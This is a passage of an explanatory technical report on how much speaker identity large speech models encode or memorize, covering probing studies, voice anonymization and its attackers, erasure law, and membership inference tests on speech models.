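# How much speaker identity large speech models memorize, and whether it can be removed

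## What a speech model can know about a speaker

A speech model is a machine learning system that takes speech as input, produces it as output, or does both. Developers train these models on recordings of real people, which capture each speaker's pitch, accent, rhythm, and throat and mouth resonances. These traits vary from person to person, and together they can identify a speaker. They also give clues to age, gender, health and origin. A model may retain some of this information after training, in forms that are easy to confuse, and removing one form can leave the others intact.

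### Where a voice enters a model

Most of the systems this report covers are speech foundation models, large models that developers train on many hours of speech and then reuse for transcription, dialogue or speech synthesis. They come in four main kinds.

A self-supervised encoder turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each short slice of sound. Training it requires no transcripts, because developers hide stretches of a recording and adjust the network until it can predict from the surrounding sound what they contained. HuBERT, which researchers at Facebook published in 2021, is the standard example. The training objective does not explicitly require the network to keep or discard information about the voice, but keeping some of it can help, because the same person is normally speaking before and during a hidden stretch. Engineers who want only the words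 add another step. In the VoicePrivacy competitions, which began in 2020, research teams disguise voices while trying to preserve the words. One of the reference systems feeds HuBERT's vectors to a second network that reduces them to a single whole number per time step. These numbers encode the spoken content, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024).

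A speech recognizer converts speech into text. The best known is OpenAI's Whisper. OpenAI trained the large-v3 version on five million hours of audio, four million of them with machine-made labels, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues. Although a recognizer outputs only text, its inner layers process the speaker's voice, and training on a person's recordings adjusts the weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) to that person's speech.

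Zero-shot text-to-speech copies a voice from a sample a few seconds long, even if the speaker is absent from the training data. A system can therefore get a voice from its training recordings or from a sample that a user supplies later. Many of these systems use a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into whole numbers (acoustic tokens) and turns them back into sound. The tokens encode the voice along with everything else audible. To synthesize speech, the system puts tokens for the desired words before the sample's acoustic tokens, and a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, continues the sequence. The continuation encodes those words in the sample's voice. The VoicePrivacy reference system that starts from HuBERT uses this method to hide a speaker by pairing her words with a stranger's acoustic tokens. The newer anonymizer *LiveAnon* (2026) uses a three-second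 sample.

An audio language model takes sound directly as input and answers in text or speech. In earlier voice assistants, a recognizer wrote a transcript, and the language model received only that. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement cascaded and contrasts it with the end-to-end design of systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the language model receives a numerical representation of the sound itself. The end-to-end design therefore passes the speaker's voice, which a transcript leaves out, to the component that also holds names, biographies and stereotypes. The paper argues that developers should give the language model access to the voice only where the task needs it.

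### Comparing two voices

Most measurements of speaker identity start from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a recording so that recordings of the same person get similar numbers. Engineers commonly train such a network to identify which of several thousand people is speaking, then discard the final layer, which makes the identification, and use the numbers from an earlier one. The extractor in an older VoicePrivacy reference system was trained to distinguish 7,232 speakers and produces 512 numbers per recording. It also works on people outside its training data, because features that separate thousands of people separate most others.

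Speaker verification is the decision whether two recordings come from the same person. Feng, Hebbar and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe two stages. In enrolment the system stores the embedding of a known speaker; in testing it compares the embedding of a new recording with the stored one. A common comparison is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings *a* and *b*:

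cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Voice-cloning researchers report the same quantity as speaker similarity (SIM), usually between a cloned voice and a real sample. A SIM of 0.5 can be a close match under one extractor and a poor match under another, so values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same extractor.

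Suppose a verifier scores ten pairs of recordings. The five same-speaker pairs score 0.82, 0.74, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.38. The five different-speaker pairs score 0.49, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05. The verifier accepts a pair as a match when its score reaches a threshold, and moving the threshold trades one error against the other:

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs missed | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
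|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.45 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, here 20%. If a disguise mixed the two groups of scores completely, no threshold would do better than chance and the EER would be 50%. A higher EER means the verifier performs worse, which helps a speaker who wants to stay hidden.

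Real tests are larger and have many more different-speaker pairs than same-speaker pairs. The 2024 VoicePrivacy evaluation set has 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. At an EER of 5%, a verifier would accept about 947 true matches and about 1,033 false ones, so more than half of its reported matches would be wrong. The harm an attacker can do at a given EER therefore depends on how many candidates the attacker must search through.

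Replacing a recording with white noise would hide the speaker, but it would also remove the words. Evaluations therefore report word error rate (WER) alongside the EER. WER is the number of words that a recognizer gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "the ferry leaves at nine on Monday" and the recognizer outputs "the ferry leaves at five Monday", it made one substitution and one deletion in seven words, a WER of 29%.

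### Four abilities

Even if a speech encoder was never trained on a woman's voice, it can produce similar vectors for two clips of her and different ones for a clip of her sister. It does this by encoding voices in general, and it holds no information about her until someone gives it a recording.

A model has memorized a training speaker if her own data left traces in it. Suppose developers trained a recognizer on the audiobooks, and it now transcribes Moen slightly better than comparable speakers who were not in its training data, even in recordings it was not trained on. An investigator could use this gap to work out that she was in the training data, which is a form of membership inference. The recognizer outputs transcripts, so it cannot imitate her or give her name, and it may be poor at telling other people's voices apart.

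Recognizing a named person means linking a voice to an identity, as when an audio language model is given a clip and returns "Ingrid Moen". He et al. got GPT-4o to name public figures from videos released after its training data ended, excluding clips whose words revealed the speaker. Naming is the least separable of the four abilities because it needs something to match the voice against. But if the user supplies a list of enrolled voices with names, the model needs no memory of Moen from training. A detector built only for Moen would separate her from everyone else but couldn't tell two strangers apart, and neither system could speak in her voice.

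Imitation means producing new speech that sounds like Moen. A zero-shot system can imitate her from a few seconds of an audiobook, with no recordings of her in its training set and no link to her name. Older synthesizers learn the voices they imitate only in training. Two of the 2024 VoicePrivacy reference systems, for example, select from 247 built-in voices by number and cannot take in a new one. A convincing clone of Moen therefore doesn't prove that a developer trained on her recordings, and it may still be possible to clone her even if a membership test finds no trace of her.

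The word "removal" changes its meaning accordingly:

| Ability | What removal would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Encoding voices in general | A verifier that works from the model's internal vectors comes close to a 50% EER for every speaker, and the words survive |
| Remembering training speakers | The model behaves as if its developers had never trained on Moen's recordings |
| Recognizing a named person | No prompt gets the model to connect Moen's voice with her name |
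| Imitating a voice | The model fails to reproduce Moen's voice even from a fresh sample, and still copies other voices |

Memory has the clearest standard for removal, which is exact retraining, where the developer trains the model again from scratch without the person's data. Unlearning methods aim for the same result with less computation by changing the trained model. Even exact retraining does not stop imitation, because a zero-shot system copies voices it never trained on.

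Encoding is hard to remove for one person because it concerns how the model handles everyone's voice. A developer can reduce it for all speakers, but the model then does worse on tasks that depend on the voice, such as labeling who said what in a meeting transcript.

A model that refuses to copy Moen's voice but copies everyone else's must be able to distinguish hers, so the operator has to keep some information about her, either in the model's weights or in a filter in front of the model. Asking a company to forget Moen may therefore conflict with asking it to prevent clones of her voice.

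### What an attacker may know

Test results also depend on what the attacker, the person trying to identify a speaker, knows about the protection. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has the most explicit scheme, which distinguishes several degrees of this knowledge. The attacker tries to match disguised recordings to enrolment recordings, whose speakers are known.

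An uninformed attacker, whom the organizers call "ignorant", does not realize that the speech is disguised. This attacker uses an ordinary verifier to compare Moen's original recordings with disguised ones, and the mismatch between them can be enough to defeat the attempt. A lazy-informed attacker has the anonymization system, which may be public, and runs the enrolment recordings through it so that both sets of recordings are processed the same way. This attacker still does not know which substitute voice the system gave each person, and still uses a verifier trained on ordinary speech.

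A semi-informed attacker also trains the verifier on disguised speech. In the 2024 competition, this attacker ran 104,014 utterances by 921 people through the system under test and trained the verifier on the output, so that the verifier could learn whatever cues survive the disguise. *Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization* (2023) reports that the protection looked substantial against a lazy-informed attacker but considerably smaller against a semi-informed one, who could partly undo the disguise.

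*Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) includes a stronger attacker, who also knows which substitute voice the system chose for each recording. Tomashenko and colleagues noted in 2021 that attackers with this knowledge identify speakers as well as they would from the original speech. They considered this case of little practical interest, because users should draw a new substitute voice at random for each conversation. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) likewise treats the semi-informed attacker as the most realistic one, a judgement that holds only while the choice of substitute voice stays secret.

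The competition has made its attackers stronger over time. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), semi-informed attackers appeared in 2020 only in the analysis after the event, and became the standard from 2022. For 2026, Miao and colleagues first train the verifier on about 9,000 hours of speech already altered by other voice-conversion systems, then tune it to the system under test. EERs from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, and an EER is of little use without a statement of what the attacker knew. An attacker can also be weak because of careless training. According to the 2024 plan, a badly trained verifier inflates the EER and gives a false sense of privacy.

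### Erasure, biometric data and voiceprints

These distinctions matter legally. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. Article 9(1) prohibits the processing of "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", subject to exceptions such as explicit consent. Because the ban depends on purpose, a recording that a company keeps for transcription does not automatically fall under it. A speaker embedding that the company computes to recognize a caller falls under it much more clearly.

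Article 17, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, entitles people to have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent or the data was processed unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for free expression. The organization that controls the data must report what it has done within one month of a request, but may take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

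Deleting Moen's audio files is simple, but her request covers a model the company trained on them only if the weights still contain personal data about her. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues EU guidance on the GDPR, proposed a way to decide such questions in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. The guidelines compare two versions of a product, one made with a person's records and one without. If an inference about the person is possible only from the first version, it relies on her data, and the product relates to her. If it is possible from both, it comes from general knowledge about the population. On this reading, a model that only encodes voices would contain no personal data about Moen. A model that has memorized information specific to her might, provided the inference could also affect her rights and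 interests.

Under the EDPB draft, an identification technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person. An EER fits this standard badly because it averages over everyone in the test. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that tests its model for membership inference, finds no significant leakage and releases it. Someone then withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The earlier test had little statistical power for that individual, so the company can say little about her. If it has deleted the original training data, it can no longer repeat the comparison with and without her records, and if it has shared the weights, it cannot recall them. The EDPB draft expressly offers no guidance on duties to erase original data, so it remains open how far Article 17 reaches into trained weights.

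Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. According to He and colleagues, the act requires a company to get informed written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and it lets people sue for statutory damages themselves, which they do in hundreds of cases a year. Many of those cases concern face recognition, where plaintiffs allege that a model stores "face geometry". He and colleagues reason by analogy that a model able to identify people by voice may store voiceprints in the same sense. They cite no ruling on an audio model. The analogy is strongest for models that can name a speaker and weaker for an encoder that has never processed a recording of the person suing.

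## Measuring the speaker information inside a model

Encoding voices in general is the easiest of the four abilities to measure, because the test needs only the model and recordings of known speakers, not the training data. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they reveal some property of the input, here the speaker.

### How a probe works

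The investigator freezes the model's weights, runs the recordings through the model, and saves one layer's hidden states, the vectors that layer produces for each slice of sound. HuBERT produces 50 vectors per second of audio, each with 768 numbers in the base version, so a ten-second clip gives 500 vectors. Averaging them over time (pooling) leaves one vector of 768 numbers per clip. The average loses most of the information about individual speech sounds but keeps steadier properties such as the voice. The investigator then trains a classifier to identify the speaker from these averages, tests it on other clips, and repeats the procedure for the next layer.

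A classifier of this kind chooses from a fixed list of people, so its accuracy depends on how long the list is. A random guess is right 5% of the time with 20 speakers and 0.002% of the time with 41,481, the number in one study below. A probe can also be a verifier, which decides whether two clips come from the same speaker and is tested on people it never trained on. This is closer to an attacker's task, and the measure is its EER.

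Either kind of probe needs a baseline. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify 100 English speakers from only the 4–8 kHz band of their recordings, and it reached 89.3% accuracy. With shuffled speaker labels it scored 1.5%, and a probe that received only each clip's duration and energy scored 5.8%. Neither baseline shows whether a probe relies on recording conditions. If everyone recorded at home on their own microphone, a probe may identify speakers partly by their rooms. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe on the encoder of Whisper-large-v3 separated clean from noisy recordings with 90.0% accuracy, so a speech model's hidden states do contain information about such conditions.

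### What a score can and cannot show

A high probe score shows that someone with the hidden states and labelled samples of the candidates' speech could work out who was speaking. It does not show that the model remembers anyone, because the probe learns the voices from the investigator's own clips. Zhou and colleagues identified 20 Mandarin speakers with 99.3% accuracy from a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised encoder. The standard version of that size was trained on English audiobooks, so the model had almost certainly never processed those voices. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy from the same kind of model on speakers from the audiobook corpus it was trained on, but that result doesn't show whether familiarity helped. Testing that requires a second model trained without those speakers, a comparison that researchers have made layer by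 layer for a recognizer.

Nor does a high score show that the model uses the information. Shen and colleagues approached this by reversing the probe. They predicted the hidden states from a set of known features: acoustic measurements, the probable speech sound at each moment, the speaker's label, grammar and word meaning. The part of the variation that the prediction misses is the unexplained variance:

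UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variation of the hidden states)

A feature's contribution is how much UV rises without it. In the ordinary wav2vec 2.0, and in a version fine-tuned to transcribe, the speaker label contributed less than the acoustic measurements or the speech sounds. Its contribution was very small in the top layers of the transcribing version, although an ordinary probe still identified speakers there well above the baseline. The top layers of a third version, fine-tuned to identify speakers, encoded almost nothing except speaker identity.

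The acoustic measurements include pitch and formants (the resonances of the throat and mouth), which also characterize a voice, so the method credits the speaker label only with the variation they don't explain. The method is also purely observational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that the model uses the speaker information would require altering that information and checking whether the output changes. An attacker doesn't need to know whether the model uses it, because a very small share of the variation can be enough to identify someone.

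Poor verification results are even harder to interpret, because a weak verifier can miss speaker information that is present. In *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liang, Li and Lee (2026) trained the same type of verifier on three versions of the same recordings. Its EER was 2.21% on the original sound, 2.57% on sound that the neural codec EnCodec had compressed and decoded, and 3.38% on EnCodec's tokens directly. The decoder works only from the tokens, so they must hold at least as much speaker information as the decoded sound. When the token verifier was then trained to imitate the embeddings of the verifier trained on the original sound, its EER fell to 2.25%. Another verifier design had an EER of 7.55% on the same tokens before that extra training. Testing with only that design would have made the codec appear to hide speakers about three times better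 than it does.

### Identity across the layers of an encoder

The broadest survey is by Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. They probed every layer of 11 encoders from four families (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM) for speaker identity and five other traits, using English speech from 1,327 people. Gender represented the acoustic quality of the voice. Pitch, tempo and energy, each classed as high, normal or low, represented prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Emotion represented paralinguistic traits, which a voice conveys alongside the words. They also probed five networks built for speaker verification. The table gives each model's percent accuracy on the validation clips at its best layer. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional front end, before the first transformer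 layer.

| Trait | Best layer in the six 12-layer encoders | Accuracy, 12-layer encoders | Accuracy, five larger encoders | Accuracy, speaker embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0–3 | 76.8–84.3 | 95.2–98.7 | 98.0–98.4 |
| Gender | 3–4 | 98.8–99.1 | 99.1–99.4 | 99.4–99.7 |
| Pitch | 0–1 | 92.2–93.2 | 92.7–94.1 | 83.7–86.3 |
| Tempo | 8–11 | 84.8–87.6 | 85.7–87.7 | 67.5–68.7 |
| Energy | 0–4 | 67.4–72.0 | 67.1–73.4 | 64.6–67.4 |
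| Emotion | 7–11 | 91.7–93.2 | 94.5–95.7 | 89.7–94.4 |

The smaller encoders fit the usual account, in which early layers encode sound and later ones encode something closer to language. Speaker identity and pitch are easiest to recover from the lowest layers, and tempo from layers near the top. In several of the larger models, though, speaker accuracy falls in the middle layers and then rises again. The 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 reaches its best speaker accuracy, 96.0%, at layer 19. Training the models to predict hidden sound may bring acoustic detail back into the upper layers. Model size alone can't explain the pattern, since Shen and colleagues saw a similar fall and rise in the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 when they probed single slices of sound.

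Engineers who use a late layer hoping that it no longer carries the speaker's identity are therefore relying on a property that varies by model. Even in models where identity fades with depth, much of it remains. Zhou and colleagues identified 98 Mandarin speakers with about 97% accuracy from the lowest layers of WavLM and about 76% from its top four.

A network built for speaker verification identifies people about as well as the best encoder but keeps much less information about their tempo and pitch. This also matters for privacy, because someone who obtains an encoder's hidden states learns more about how a person was speaking than they would from a speaker embedding.

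Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Chiu and colleagues labelled every clip from two large read-speech collections "neutral", and those make up 84% of the corpus, so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about 84% on emotion. They split the clips at random, so clips from one recording session could land in both the training and validation sets. They also trained each probe for a single pass through the data, roughly 200 weight updates. Given what Liang and colleagues found with weak verifiers, the 77–84% for identity in the smaller models looks more like a lower bound than an estimate.

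### From recognizer to language model

Training a model to transcribe speech reduces the speaker information in its layers but does not remove it. In a small Whisper model, Zhou and colleagues identified the 20 Mandarin speakers with 97.5% accuracy at the third encoder layer and 92.0% at the last, though distinguishing 20 speakers is an easy test. *Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMS* (2026) reports that the output layer of an encoder trained only for transcription gave a language model too little speaker information to label who said what in a conversation.

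In an audio language model, sound passes through an encoder and usually a connecting layer before it reaches the language model, and information about a speaker's traits might weaken at any of these points. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) trained one classifier, with a separate output for each trait, on the intermediate representations of such pipelines. Their data covered demographic traits and emotional state, and included a corpus with expressive prosody that they collected through an interactive website. How much leaked depended on both the stage and the trait, as did how well masking suppressed chosen traits. Testing one trait at one stage therefore can't show that a pipeline protects its speakers in general. Dialogue models that listen while they talk also leak identity through their hidden states.

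Asking such a model about a voice reveals much less speaker information than probing it. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) played pairs of clips to six audio language models and asked each to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the speaker was the same. On the standard VoxCeleb1 test of celebrity interviews, equal error rates (EERs) ran from 22.6% for a GPT-4o audio model to 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, against 0.89% for a dedicated verifier. Four of the models identified the speaker's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, and much of their success seems to come from this ability. On a list with no mixed-gender pairs, the GPT-4o model's EER rose to 38.9%.

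Part of the weakness comes from the method, because no model used more than 16 different confidence values. All six models also predate the current generation. A model may contain speaker information that it hasn't learned to report, so a poor answer to a prompt is not evidence that the hidden states are anonymous. *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the EER of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni to 4.37% by training first its encoder and then its language model on the task. Since the training changed the encoder under test, this result measures what the model can learn rather than what it already encoded.

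### Speaker information in speech tokens

Many newer speech models work on tokens, and developers have often hoped that converting speech to tokens would remove the voice. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes that researchers have often assumed this without enough verification. The conversion usually works by clustering. An algorithm called k-means sorts a large sample of HuBERT vectors into, say, 1,024 groups, and each new vector is replaced by the number of the nearest group. If the groups corresponded to speech sounds, the number would identify the sound, and the remainder (the vector minus the centre of its group) would contain the voice.

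Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, tested that idea by training probes on each part separately:

| Input to the probe | Speech sounds misidentified | Speaker EER |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT layer 4, full vectors | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| Layer 4, tokens | 29.8% | 18.8% |
| Layer 4, remainder | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| HuBERT layer 9, full vectors | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Layer 9, tokens | 23.4% | 21.5% |
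| Layer 9, remainder | 8.3% | 7.3% |

Tokens make speakers harder to identify, but an EER of 19–22% is still far below the 50% expected if the speaker were hidden, and tokens also lose information about speech sounds. The remainder, the part of each vector that the token leaves out, is nearly as informative as the full vector about both the speaker and the speech sounds. Clustering therefore acts as lossy compression of both. When Yeh and Tang clustered the remainder again, using up to eight tokens per slice, and tuned the groups, the EER on layer 4 fell back to 5.9%.

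Counts of a clip's tokens can be enough to identify the speaker. Zhou and colleagues gave their probe only the number of times each HuBERT token occurred in a clip, not the order. Using tokens from the last layer, it identified the speaker 40.7% of the time when there were 50 possible tokens and 84.2% when there were 1,000. With more possible tokens, two people's versions of the same vowel can get different ones. Compression also limits speaker information, but only when it is severe. In a larger experiment, Liang and colleagues reached an EER of 1.05% from EnCodec tokens at 24 kilobits per second, 3.06% at 3 kilobits and 9.24% at 1.5.

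Some tokenizers have separate streams for words and voice. In *DSA-Tokenizer*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one stream to support transcription and the other to reconstruct the audio. A probe identified the speaker 2.35% of the time from the word stream and 23.65% of the time from the voice stream. The split was cleaner than in the rival tokenizers they tested, though 2.35% is many times the chance rate if the probe had to choose among all 1,251 people in VoxCeleb1.

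Another, more demanding test combines the word tokens from one recording with the voice tokens from another. SAC, a rival two-stream tokenizer, had a WER of 2.03% when rebuilding ordinary English recordings but 90.22% on the mixed ones, so its voice stream had evidently been carrying some of the words.

### Why voice and words are hard to separate

Speaker identity is hard to separate from speech content because both depend partly on the vocal tract. Its resonances distinguish one vowel from another, and its size and shape help distinguish one person from another. Zhou and colleagues split speech into pitch and spectral envelope (the broad pattern of resonances), then rebuilt it with one of the two taken from another speaker. According to a standard speaker verifier, recordings that kept the original envelope retained 79.3% of their similarity to the original speaker, while those that kept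 only the original pitch retained 26.2%. Most of what the verifier relies on is therefore in the same part of the signal that distinguishes "bit" from "bet".

Pitch also carries information about who is speaking. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) reports that a network trained only on the pitch of recordings identified speakers with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 94.3% from full spectrograms. A verifier trained on ordinary speech may still make little use of pitch, because it has other cues to rely on. Pitch marks questions and emphasis, and in Mandarin it distinguishes words, so flattening it to hide the speaker also removes some of the meaning.

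However, Shen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the speaker information in wav2vec 2.0 occupied directions at right angles to those for speech sounds and tone. If the separation were complete, an engineer could delete the speaker's directions and keep the words, but attempts to train identity out suggest that it isn't. *21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) describes a codec trained with a penalty for tokens from which a classifier can recognize the speaker. A newly trained probe choosing among 41,481 speakers still identified the right one 5.14% of the time, down from 7.36% without the penalty, while the word error rate on rebuilt speech rose from 4.7% to 9.5%. Training stopped before the codec had fully converged, so a longer run might have improved both results.

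Many tasks also need information about the speaker's voice. A recognizer can use a speaker's accent to interpret an ambiguous vowel correctly, and an assistant that ignores tone will take a sarcastic "great" literally. To label who said what, the speaker-attributed recognizer joins the encoder's output to that of an earlier layer, because retraining the encoder made the transcripts worse.

Thebaud and colleagues instead fed a language model an embedding from a separate speaker verification network. After light training, a small model with 1.1 billion weights reached an equal error rate of 1.87% on the standard VoxCeleb1 test. An operator using this design could supply the embedding for meeting minutes and withhold it for dictation, though the embedding is more clearly biometric data than a recognizer's hidden states.

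## Testing whether a model remembers the speakers it was trained on

A test for memory, unlike a probe, needs two groups of people who are alike except that the model was trained on recordings of only one group. If the model's outputs differ between the groups, the model has retained something from those recordings. Much of the published evidence depends on whether the groups were otherwise alike.

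### Recordings and speakers

A recording-level membership test checks whether one particular recording was in the training data, while a speaker-level test checks whether any recording of a given person was. An investigator running a speaker-level test may have none of the recordings the developers used. Ingrid Moen, the audiobook reader of the earlier examples, would usually need this kind of test, because she can record new clips or find old ones but can't know which of them a company collected. *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) makes this argument for speaker recognizers, the networks that compute speaker embeddings.

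Training on one clip also affects how a model handles other clips of the same voice, so a speaker-level test can succeed on clips that the developers never used. A speaker recognizer clusters a person's clips more tightly, and keeps them further from other people's, if that person was in its training data. One recognizer that Chen and colleagues trained on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, had an equal error rate of 0.31% on its training clips and 8.08% on people it was not trained on. Part of that advantage extends to new clips of the training speakers, which have the same pitch, accent and resonances. A speech recognizer makes slightly fewer errors on speakers from its training data, and a voice cloner copies their voices slightly more closely.

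### From a score to an AUC

The attacker needs a score that tends to be higher for members (people in the training data) than for non-members. For a speech recognizer, it could be the share of words transcribed correctly. The attacker also needs people whose membership is known, to learn which scores are typical of each group. Companies rarely publish whose recordings they trained on, so the attacker usually trains a similar model, called a shadow model, on other people's recordings. Because the attacker chose the shadow model's training data, they know who is in it.

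Suppose the shadow recognizer gets 97%, 95%, 92% and 88% of the words right in new clips of four members, and 94%, 90%, 87% and 83% for four non-members. With a threshold of 91%, the test correctly identifies three of the four members and wrongly flags one of the four non-members. If the company's recognizer gets 93% of Moen's words right, the test classifies Moen as a member, but this is weak evidence.

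The AUC measures how well the scores separate members from non-members without fixing a threshold. Here the member has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81.

A test can have a high AUC and still be useless for accusing anyone, because an accusation needs a very low rate of false alarms. Many papers therefore also report the share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members. With ten clips per person, none of them from training, Chen and colleagues caught 10.2% of members on average at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If 100,000 people took this test and the company had trained on 1,000 of them, the test would correctly flag 102 people, wrongly flag 99, and miss the other 898 members.

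### The early attacks

Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019) published the first membership attack on speech models in *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*. They attacked speaker identification networks, which choose the speaker of a three-second clip from a fixed list. These networks tend to be more confident about clips from their training data, so the attack used only the probabilities of the three most likely speakers. It was right 87.9% of the time on LibriSpeech and 82.8% on VOiCES, a set of distant recordings with echo and background noise.

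They also tested defenses. When a network returned a ranking of speakers without probabilities, the attack fell to chance and identification stayed as accurate as before. This defense doesn't change the weights, so they keep whatever they retained about the speakers. Another defense, distillation, trains a network on the softened outputs of a second network. At the strongest setting, it reduced the attack to 52.8% on LibriSpeech, which has clean recordings, and 51.3% on VOiCES, which has noisy ones. Identification accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.1% on LibriSpeech but rose from 77.8% to 81.2% on VOiCES.

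An attack can perform close to chance on average and still expose some speakers. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues (2021) attacked speech recognizers using the difference in word error rate between training data and other data. After strong regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, the attack's overall accuracy was only 52%. Yet for 25.3% of speakers, it still predicted membership with a precision above 75%. Comparing the 25.3% with random guessing would help check it, since some speakers will pass 75% by luck if the test has few clips of each. If the figure holds, the attack could still count as successful under the EDPB's draft guidelines, despite its low average accuracy.

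In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models*, Tseng, Kao and Lee (2022) tested self-supervised encoders such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. For each speaker, they averaged the vectors within each clip and measured how similar the averages were, expecting more similarity for speakers in the training data. This score gave an AUC of about 0.97 on HuBERT. They then trained a small network to replace the similarity formula, and the speaker-level AUC exceeded 0.999 on all four encoders they tested. The recording-level AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. The speaker-level attack worked equally well when the researchers played the audio backwards.

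Those numbers look suspiciously good. At speaker level, the small network learned from just two people, those with the highest and lowest scores, and neither was in the encoders' training data. The members came from a LibriSpeech training set, and the non-members from either LibriSpeech's separate development and test sets or VCTK, a different corpus.

Chen and colleagues used a safer design, dividing the speakers within each of three corpora into groups so that training speakers and unseen speakers came from the same source. They also withheld half of each training speaker's clips for the test. They used 103 features to measure how tightly a person's clips clustered and how far they lay from other people's. The AUC on withheld clips ranged from 0.700 to 0.994 across five recognizers. Networks trained with an objective that pulls one speaker's clips together were generally easier to attack.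 The attack was weakest on a Mandarin corpus with few recordings per person, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recognizers memorize such speakers less.

Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, gave the attacker more access to a speech recognizer. Besides the transcript, the attacker could compute the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, which measures how badly the model's raw output fits the correct transcript. They also measured how the loss changed after adding noise to the clip, either random noise or noise calculated to cause errors (adversarial noise). For the recording-level test, they drew both groups of clips from the same speakers, so a familiar voice could not give the answer away. For the speaker-level test, they used only clips of members that were absent from training. The AUCs below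 are for an attacker whose shadow model is identical to the target, which is the best case:

| What the attacker uses | Recording-level AUC | Speaker-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors | 0.760 | 0.830 |
| Losses | 0.933 | 0.821 |
| Losses, with random noise | 0.928 | 0.848 |
| Losses, with adversarial noise | 0.942 | 0.806 |

Access to the loss makes it much easier to tell whether a recording was in the training data, but it hardly helps with telling whether a speaker was. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that this is because training minimizes the loss on particular recordings, with no term for speakers. The attack barely weakened when the shadow model had the same design but different training data. When the design was different, the score for the combination of losses and both kinds of noise fell to 0.813 for recordings and 0.650 for speakers, so an outside auditor who doesn't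 know a model's design should expect much lower scores than those in the table. Researchers who remove a speaker from a recognizer use the same kind of test to check the removal.

### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate the training recordings from the others without running the model. If it succeeds, the two sets differ in some way unrelated to memory, and an attack on the model may be detecting the same difference. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, applied this check to two audio language models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. They chose these models because the developers have documented which recordings were in the training data.

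Dong and colleagues took 2,000 to 5,000 items from each of eight datasets, half from the official training split and half from the test split. The model produced a text for each item, usually a transcript, and the attacker measured the model's confidence in that text. A classifier combined 30 such measures into one score. Of the three blind baselines, one used only file statistics (duration, file size and word count), one used only the words themselves, and one used only acoustic features such as loudness, pitch and the shape of the spectrum.

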